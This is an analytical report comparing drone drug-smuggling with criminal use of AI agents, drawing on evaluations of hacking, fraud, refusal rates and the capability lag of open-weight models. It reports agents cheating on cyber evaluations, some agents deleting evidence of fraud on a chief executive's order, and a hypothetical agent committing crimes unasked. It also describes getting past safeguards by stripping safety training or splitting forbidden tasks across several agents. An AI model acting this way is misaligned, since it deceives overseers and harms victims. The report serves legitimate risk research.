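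Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still be high. The test conditions limit the findings more than the sample size does. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what members of the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. In July 2026 AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some earlier successes may not reflect the skill that a task was meant to test.

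### Winning a stranger's trust

Romance-baiting scams, in which a fake romantic partner steers the victim into a fraudulent investment, need a large staff. Many of the workers are trafficked or coerced, and each manages dozens of conversations at once. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled trial of whether an AI agent could replace them. Participants chatted over seven days with an AI agent or a human operator. They trusted the AI more (p < 0.01) and did what it asked in 46% of cases, compared with 18% for the human.

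The comparison with a human is more useful than the 46% itself, which shouldn't be read as a success rate for fraud. Complying with a request during a study is very different from sending a stranger one's savings. A scam boss only needs an agent that performs nearly as well as his workers, because it can hold thousands of conversations and doesn't need to be housed, guarded or paid. The studio that ran dating apps on Claude had already found this out with paying customers.

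A much larger test seems to contradict this. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with requests for help with romance scams, impersonating chief executives and identity theft. The requests covered six stages of a fraud, from planning to scaling up, and were written as if from a lone amateur, a lone technician or an organised group. Of the 20,088 graded answers, 88.5% scored one or two on a six-point usability scale, meaning that the model refused or offered only generic information. About two thirds of the answers were no better than what a web search would give.

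Mai and colleagues tested whether a model gives a fraudster useful advice and materials, while the trial tested whether it can do the fraudster's talking. Someone who already runs scams has little use for the advice but would save a great deal on staff if a model did the talking. The larger test left out cloned voices and faked video. An AI model did the grading, and its grades matched those of human experts somewhat less closely than the experts' grades matched one another.

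The answers depended far more on the model than on the type of criminal asking. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been retrained to remove their safety limits, and 22.5% of their answers were ready to use or better, compared with 5.6% across all the models. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* concludes that safety training, rather than capability, determines the risk, since larger and newer models gave no more help. That is reasonable for advice on fraud, which an old model can give about as well as a new one, but not for hacking, where GPT-6 Astra always solved a network that GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

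### Running a small business

Nobody seems to have tested an agent on smuggling logistics, and it would be hard to do so responsibly. The nearest substitute is a simulated business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine over a long period, which meant ordering stock, setting prices and avoiding running out of cash. Each task was simple, but performance often got worse over time, and the paper suggests that agents lacked "long-term coherence", the ability to keep pursuing a plan. It also notes that people could misuse an agent's ability to acquire capital and manage resources.

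That result dates from February 2025 and probably understates what agents can do now. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, and the model could not have succeeded without keeping track of its plan. But breaking into a network has a clear end, unlike running a business.

Researchers have since built longer and more complicated tests. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of a supermarket, of up to four online shops that share a warehouse, and of a vending machine over a whole year, and adds one in which the agent manages vending at separate sites. The last two are most like smuggling, because stock in the wrong place is as bad as no stock. *AutoVend* also points out that scoring agents by the money they end up with doesn't show much about why they succeeded or failed. The reason would matter a lot to a trafficker, because an agent that orders too cautiously would only earn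 him less, while one that occasionally sends a shipment to the wrong port could ruin him.

### How often models refuse

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) describes a test in which each of a range of models received 200 requests in ordinary chat, spread across 14 categories of harm. The models declined about 95% of requests about violent crimes and 92% of those about sex crimes, but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, a category in which many questions have innocent uses.

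Refusals are harder to count for agents, which may stop halfway through a task or carry on and do it badly. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that AgentHarm, a widely used test of agents, therefore has two measures. A score from 0 to 1 records how much of the harmful task the agent completed, and a separate judgement records whether it refused at any point. An agent with a low harm score may be well behaved or merely incompetent, and only the incompetent kind becomes more dangerous as models improve.

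AI agents that operate a phone refuse far less often than refusal rates in chat suggest. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested them on six categories of misuse. Four open-weight agents never refused, and a larger one, Qwen3.5-Plus, refused 2.2% of tasks at the first step. Commercial agents did better when a task was openly malicious, such as a personal attack, but they rarely reacted when an ordinary-looking action hid the harm, even when the harm was severe.

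The commercial agents' weakness matters most for trafficking, where the paperwork looks like an ordinary freight broker's. A model that refuses 95% of requests about violence may refuse almost no requests for this paperwork. Refusals probably protect better against extortion and hacking, where the request itself is often suspicious.

### The lag before abilities escape oversight

A company that runs its own model can monitor users, ban accounts and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it permanently loses those powers. Users can also remove the model's safety training, and some models have little to remove. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.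 On safety, it didn’t*.

How soon a tested ability becomes available without oversight therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. To measure the gap, researchers give both kinds the same tests, find the closed model whose scores the open one matches, and count the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the ranges and 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each task. The research group Epoch AI uses its Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open-weight model scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, made its own comparison in July. The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which used three new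 ranges with stronger defences.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models | 6–7 months |
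| AISI, three newer ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on The Last Ones than on short tasks, which suggests that open-weight models are weaker at sustaining a long attack than at individual skills. AISI trusts the range result less because it comes from a small number of ranges. Researchers also disagree on whether open models lag most in hacking. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in general ability at four months, shorter than its later figure for hacking. CAISI's comparison implies the reverse, with GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general ability and four in hacking.

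If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November 2026, between mid-March and mid-June 2027. It could also take longer. AISI warned in July that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since partly resolved that doubt by matching Mythos 5, but neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

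Open-weight models are also cheap. At advertised prices, one long run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per attack, before users received the update.

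A criminal may have to wait longer than these lags imply, because the largest models need expensive hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a home computer catch up with the best ones within a year. Someone who cannot wait can rent a server, but that creates a customer account that police could find.

### Physical work

The clearest warning against treating test scores as real-world ability comes from biology. AI models had outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether that knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly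 chosen half could also use the best AI models of the time. Nobody taught the participants any technique, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument.

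The trial does not rule out a benefit from AI. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and the researchers' pooled estimate is a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Experts and forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish, so they were wrong about both the difficulty and the benefit. The models tested are now about 18 months old.

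The more lasting lesson for a criminal group is that AI can replace computer work more readily than physical work. An agent can do all of a hack because hacking happens entirely on a computer. Building a hull, loading a drone or landing a cargo takes physical work, and drone pilots told Ginn and Goodwin that gangs lacked skilled people. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and its supplies, so their trial did not measure help with finding suppliers and placing orders. An agent with a browser might well be more useful for those tasks than at the bench.

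### Partners and failures

Researchers have measured trust among study participants, who risk little. A supplier who gives a stranger a tonne of cocaine on credit risks his money and his freedom, and has good reason to suspect that the stranger is an undercover officer. The traffickers Kenney studied dealt with this by working through brokers, relatives and friends. An AI agent has no relatives and cannot be threatened, so a human would probably still have to vouch for the deal. No published test seems to cover this situation.

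Failure also has much less serious consequences in a test than in a real crime. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that tests of hacking ability should consider how attackers operate and how much damage they could do. AISI's older ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent could keep making mistakes until it found a way in.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that an agent succeeds on a share s of its attempts, and that each failure has a chance c of ending the whole operation, through an arrest or the loss of money the group cannot replace. If the group keeps trying, its chance of succeeding before it is stopped is

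s / (s + c × (1 − s)).

GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so suppose a criminal group using the agent has a 30% chance of success on each attempt and keeps trying until it succeeds or a failure ends the operation. If 2% of failures end the operation, which may be about right for a careful hacker abroad, the group eventually succeeds about 96% of the time. If half of them do, it succeeds 46% of the time. For a small smuggling group that stakes everything on one shipment, almost any failure ends the operation, so its chance of success is only about 30%.

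## How far the record of drones predicts the misuse of AI agents

The record of drones can predict the misuse of AI agents only if the factors that sped up or slowed drone smuggling also affect agents. Smugglers benefit from uncrewed vehicles because there is no crew to inform on them, they can accept losing the vehicle, the operator stays far away, the parts are cheap, and a pre-programmed vehicle needs no communication link that police could trace. Whether criminals get the same benefits from an AI agent depends largely on whether its model is open-weight or hosted by the developer, who can then monitor users and cut them off.

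### Which advantages carry over

Unlike an arrested sailor, an AI agent cannot trade information for a shorter sentence. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) make a similar point about terrorists in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. A human mentor can answer questions that a bomb-making manual cannot, but any conversation with him may reach an informer. A model can answer them without letting another person in on the plot. But the developer of a hosted model may hold a complete record of the criminal's instructions, which could be better evidence than a sailor's memory. An open-weight model run on the criminal's own computer leaves the developer no such record, although police may still seize the computer.

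Kenney found that cells kept apart for secrecy cannot easily learn from one another's mistakes. Unlike drones, agents let an organiser divide a job among several of them, withhold the full plan from each, and still read all their logs. Splitting a job can also get around safety limits. Gian Maria Campedelli's *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) lists an experiment in which a group of agents produced forbidden attack code by delegating parts of the task to one another.

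Failed attempts cost far less with agents than with vessels. Suppose a group needs 20 failures before a method works. Using $500 quadcopters and flying one a night, it would spend $10,000 and about three weeks. Using basic narco-submarines at $150,000 each, it would spend $3 million, and a yard that finishes one every three months would need five years to build them. Twenty runs like the ones in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network cost about $3,400, and the group could start them all at once and have most of the results within a day. Real networks have defenders who may notice, so this comparison makes agents look better than they would be in practice. Even so, the group would have a full log of each failed agent run, which it would not get from a sunken boat.

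The success rate needed to break even is also very different. An uncrewed boat has to arrive almost as often as a crewed one, because a lost boat takes scarce and valuable cargo with it. An extortionist's agent puts no cargo at risk, and one ransom can pay for hundreds of failed runs if failures have no other consequences and there are plenty of targets.

Using the same agent to book a container carrying 100 kilograms of cocaine raises the same problem as the boat. The load is worth €1.5 million at European wholesale prices. If the agent saves a broker's fee of €10,000 (an invented figure) but lowers the chance of arrival by two thirds of a percentage point, the expected loss cancels the saving. A trafficker therefore has good reason to be much more cautious than an extortionist about using the same software.

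Autonomous systems add less distance between criminals and their crimes than one might expect, since drug organisers already stay ashore and hackers often work from another country. But the added distance may make people more willing to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) argues that AI would increase both anonymity and psychological distance from victims. It notes that even military drone operators frequently develop post-traumatic stress, because they still have to watch their targets. Someone who runs a thousand automated fake companions, by contrast, never has to read their conversations with victims.

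Drones and AI agents can both be built from cheap parts. Diálogo reports Colombian estimates of under $6,000 for a vessel's navigation systems and $150,000 to $200,000 for a whole semi-submersible. Open-weight models are free to download, though the largest need expensive hardware. Criminals can also steal access. In a Brookings commentary, Vanda Felbab-Brown expects smugglers to copy the electronic identities of licensed drones, much as the ShinyHunters suspects used their victims' API keys.

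Agents differ most from drug vessels in how much they depend on an outside link. Because no known drug vessel has adaptive autonomy, a smuggler has to choose between a vessel controlled over a satellite link, which a company can cut, and a pre-programmed vessel, which cannot react. An agent on a hosted model is like the satellite-linked vessel, because the model's provider can cut off its access. An agent on an open-weight model can react to what it finds without any link to the model's developer. It still needs the internet to reach a victim, and a hosting company can shut down a rented server, but nothing in the smuggling record is both as independent and as adaptable.

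| What helps a smuggler | Uncrewed drug vessel | Agent on a hosted model | Agent on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accomplice who can talk | Nobody aboard, but people ashore | No accomplice, but the developer may have a record | No accomplice and no developer's record |
| Expendable attempts | Only with a cheap hull | Yes, until the developer closes the account | Yes |
| Distance | Small gain | Small gain | Small gain |
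| Cheap parts | Yes, apart from the hull | Subscription or stolen key | Free model, sometimes costly hardware |
| No link to a company | Only if it cannot react | No | Yes, and it can still react |

### Three readings of the record

The case for expecting quick misuse is that trafficking groups have money and are good at combining other people's products. Roberto Uchôa, a former Brazilian federal police officer, told Diálogo that innovation becomes a permanent part of a trafficking group's strategy once "surplus profits allow for self-financing". In *The Subaquatic Frontier of Drug Trafficking* he calls such groups "systems integrators", because they combine commercial technologies that others developed. That skill should suit AI agents well, since the developer has already done the hardest part. Uchôa also sees Spain and Portugal as a place where gangs test methods before copying them elsewhere.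 The RUSI paper likewise predicts that a longer-range uncrewed vessel is only a matter of time. Recent AI crime fits this view, since extortion with coding agents went from the first known case to routine use by several groups in about a year.

The drone evidence for this reading is weaker than its supporters suggest. Uchôa writes that criminals have "fully operationalized" the new technology, but the vessel he describes was empty and apparently still being tested. Kempkey and colleagues cite 260 cartel drone attacks in the first half of 2023, but that is the number of explosive devices, not attacks. According to the Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech*, Europol described the years from 2010 to 2025 as a "15-year learning process" for criminal early adopters of drones, which sounds more like persistence than speed. Rich groups do seem to try new machines early, but that is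 weak evidence of when they will depend on them.

The opposite view is that criminals stick with methods that work. No long-range uncrewed vessel is known to have delivered a load, and most drugs still travel in trucks, cars and containers. RUSI quotes a US Coast Guard commander who conceded in 2021 that smugglers might find their existing methods better than uncrewed ones.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why legal businesses also adopt new technology slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Learning is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences, as with self-driving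 cars, and much of what an organisation knows is not written down. Smuggling networks also face serious consequences for mistakes and rely on unwritten knowledge.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend this argument to misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, they point out that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They are optimistic about misuse because they think society can strengthen its defences. Exempting misuse makes sense for one extortionist with a laptop, but less so for a trafficking network, which has to coordinate suppliers, dock workers and buyers who have no reason to change their habits.

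Evidence from terrorism gives some support to the prediction that misuse of AI agents will start slowly. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2025 review by David Wells, who called terrorists' use of generative AI "ad hoc and experimental" and found no public case in which it provided a capability that was hard to get elsewhere. They add that decades of freely available bomb-making manuals did not produce a surge of sophisticated attacks, because carrying out an attack was the hard part. They expect more capable agents to narrow the gap between knowing how to carry out an attack and doing it, and agents have improved a great deal since Wells wrote.

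On the remaining view, drones are a poor guide to the misuse of AI agents. *How Drone Warfare in Ukraine Can Translate to Organized Crime* (Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, 2025) notes that drones "need to be piloted, assembled, transported and met", so a gang that wants more flights needs more skilled people. Kempkey and colleagues find that what has passed from war zones to criminals so far is human skill, which people acquire slowly. According to *The Subaquatic Frontier of Drug Trafficking*, submarine networks have even kidnapped naval engineers for their expertise. A software agent supplies part of the skill, and copying it costs almost nothing. Police can also arrest a builder, as they did in 2022 with Óscar Moreno Ricardo, the "King of the Semi-Submersibles", but nobody can take back a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them.

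The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for moving from the claim that impacts arrive gradually to the claim that AI continues the pattern of past technologies. The same objection applies to forecasts based on drones, because their slow spread does not show that AI agents are the same kind of technology. AI agents can be copied, but copying solves only the shortage of skill. Criminals would still have to find a trustworthy supplier and land a cargo, and forum users without programming experience still struggled with AI-written code in 2025.

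Campedelli offers a way to decide between these views for each crime. He asks whether the crime requires physical abilities that current AI lacks, and whether criminals can realistically get the tools or only armies and laboratories have them. Fraud and hacking require no physical presence, and the tools are sold openly, so agents should spread there much faster than drones did. Robbery and smuggling still need people or machines on the spot, so the slow adoption of uncrewed vessels is probably the best guide available. The exception is the office work behind these crimes, where a trafficker's caution will depend on how much harm one mistake would do him.

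### Forecasts from 2018 and 2026

Brundage and colleagues published their report in February 2018 and considered only AI that existed or was plausible within five years, a period that ended about three months after the release of ChatGPT. They described their scenarios as illustrations and gave no probabilities, so the scenarios are hard to prove wrong. The table compares seven of their expectations with the record up to early December 2026.

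| Expectation in 2018 | What criminals and others have done | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots win victims' trust in long conversations | Routine in romance scams and fake dating profiles | Right |
| AI picks targets, evades detection and reacts to defenders | Agents did most of the hacking in extortion cases from 2025 | Right |
| AI talks to ransom victims and processes payments | Agents set demands and wrote notes; people still handled the extortion | Partly right |
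| AI finds new security flaws | Spies in China used agents for this; no credible account on criminal forums | Right for spies |
| Commercial drones carry explosives | Regular in Mexico by about 2021 | Right, but without much AI |
| Drones attack in coordinated swarms | Ukrainian units by 2025, with a person choosing the target | Right for armies |
| Autonomous attacks where no remote link is possible | No documented criminal case | Not yet |

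The digital forecasts were more accurate about what would happen than about when. The clearest cases of criminals using agents date from 2025 and 2026, two or three years after the five-year forecast period ended. This is a minor fault, because the period applied to the technology rather than to its adoption. In a survey of people attending Black Hat, a security conference, 62% expected attackers to use AI sooner, within 12 months, although Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case. Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks to become more finely targeted, which fits the case of an extortionist whose agent read victims' accounts before deciding how much to demand.

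Forecasts of physical attacks were right about drones but have so far been mostly wrong about what AI would add for criminals. Brundage and colleagues knew that non-state groups such as the Islamic State were already attacking with hobby drones that carried explosives, and said the threat existed without AI. They expected autonomy to matter where jammers cut the link between a drone and its pilot. But Mexican criminals have reportedly obtained fibre-optic drones, which are a much simpler way to avoid jamming.

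Brundage and colleagues also thought that governments could control drones more easily than software, because one company, DJI, made about 70% of consumer drones and shops could refuse a sale. So far, the reverse has been true. Cartels can buy drones more easily than firearms, while the developer of a hosted model can read a criminal's instructions and close the account. They did briefly suggest that large models in companies' clouds might become a point of control, but open-weight models weaken that control within months.

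Felbab-Brown's February 2026 forecasts for Brookings concern a later stage. She expects fishing boats at the edge of a country's waters to launch swarms of small sea drones, with AI helping the drones adapt their routes to shore. The short crossing and small loads make this plausible, but no smuggler is known to have the adaptive autonomy it requires. She also predicts that automation will put gunmen and lookouts out of work, much as it may in the legal economy, and asks whether tens of thousands of them will become roving bandits.

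There is little sign of such layoffs yet. Uncrewed vessels still need people ashore, and the Jalisco cartel has reportedly created jobs for dedicated drone operators. Layoffs seem likelier to start in scam centres, where the work is typing. The dating studio that ran on Claude has already handed most of its typing to the model. Many scam workers are held against their will, so they would benefit from losing the job if their bosses freed them.

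### Obedient agents and liability

The record of drones is evidence about only one kind of AI crime, the kind people commit with AI. Campedelli uses Hayward and Maas's 2021 division of AI crime into crimes with AI, against AI and by AI. A smuggler who steers a drone commits a crime with a machine, and so does an extortionist who uses a coding agent. Crimes against AI include corrupting the data that a model learns from. In a crime by AI, the system takes an unlawful step that nobody ordered, which a quadcopter cannot do. For example, pricing software in Germany's petrol market learned to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers.

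Unlike drones, AI agents can refuse to take part in a crime. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which a chief executive tells a company's AI agent to delete messages that contain evidence of fraud and violence against an employee. The best response was to call for help for the employee. Some agents refused, while others deleted the messages, in some cases after plainly reasoning about the crime. One explained that it had deleted them "to protect the firm from liability". A criminal therefore cannot count on every agent to obey, but can try several and keep one that does. The obvious choice is an open-weight model with its safety training removed, which is another reason to expect criminals to move towards such models.

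*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a case in which the user wants nothing illegal but the agent commits a crime to reach the goal. In one hypothetical scenario, the agent has people set up a company, arrange its finances and hold meetings, and the user is shocked when he returns and sees what he has started. An uncrewed vessel lets criminals avoid using a crew who could talk about the crime, but an agent that needs physical work done may have to recruit people who could.

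In principle, the law already covers someone who knowingly orders a crime. A trafficker who tells an agent to hide cocaine in a shipment of fruit intends the offence as clearly as one who tells a clerk to do it. Campedelli thinks responsibility is easier to trace when people use agents to commit a crime than when the crime emerges from the agents' behaviour. In the second case he sees a "liability gap", because the user, the owner and the programmer can each say they did not intend the crime.

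A criminal might exploit that gap by asking only for the cheapest way to move a client's goods and leaving the agent to falsify the customs form. Prosecutors would then have to show that he knew of the risk. If the agent is hosted, its log might prove that he read and approved the plan, but if he runs an open-weight model himself, he can delete the log. Courts have long dealt with bosses who give vague orders to human subordinates, but those subordinates could testify, and an AI agent cannot.

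Developers are further from the crime, like the maker of a cargo drone who doesn't know that a gang will buy it. Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, and argue that such restrictions would help for only a few months, until similar models become widely available. Their earlier essay argues that a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is marketing or phishing, so defences belong at later stages, such as email filters and browsers. The equivalent defence against drone smuggling is at the landing place. Their argument is strong for a single request but weaker for a hosted account, where the developer can compare thousands of requests. It is strong again when a criminal divides the work among several companies' models.

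### Five predictions

These predictions run to the end of 2028. Those about physical work are based on the record of uncrewed vessels, and those about digital work are based on the newer evidence on agents.

- Extortionists will move to open-weight models. Of the agents that police can identify on computers seized in extortion cases in 2028, most will run on such models. The prediction fails if most of those computers contain accounts or stolen keys for hosted models. Seized computers are a better test than developers' reports, which leave out open-weight use.
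- The first well-documented use of an AI agent by a drug trafficking group will be for paperwork, messages or money. A seized drug vehicle with software that recognises patrols and steers around them would refute this, if it came to light before any court file or seized phone showed an agent doing a trafficker's office work.
- Uncrewed vessels will make up fewer than one in ten of the loaded semi-submersibles that navies stop in any year. One year at or above that share would be enough to refute this. If crewed vessels were then five times as easy to catch, the uncrewed kind would already be making more than a third of the voyages.
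- Scam centres will shed typists before cartels shed gunmen. This is the least certain of the five, because nobody publishes good staff numbers for either. It would be wrong if raids in 2028 found as many people typing messages, for each dollar stolen, as raids did in 2025, or if a cartel had clearly replaced a large part of its armed force with drones by then.
- Courts will convict people who order crimes from agents under laws that already exist. An acquittal that a higher court upheld on the ground that the agent, and not the defendant, chose to commit the crime would count against this. An acquittal for lack of evidence would not, and deleted logs may well cause some of those.
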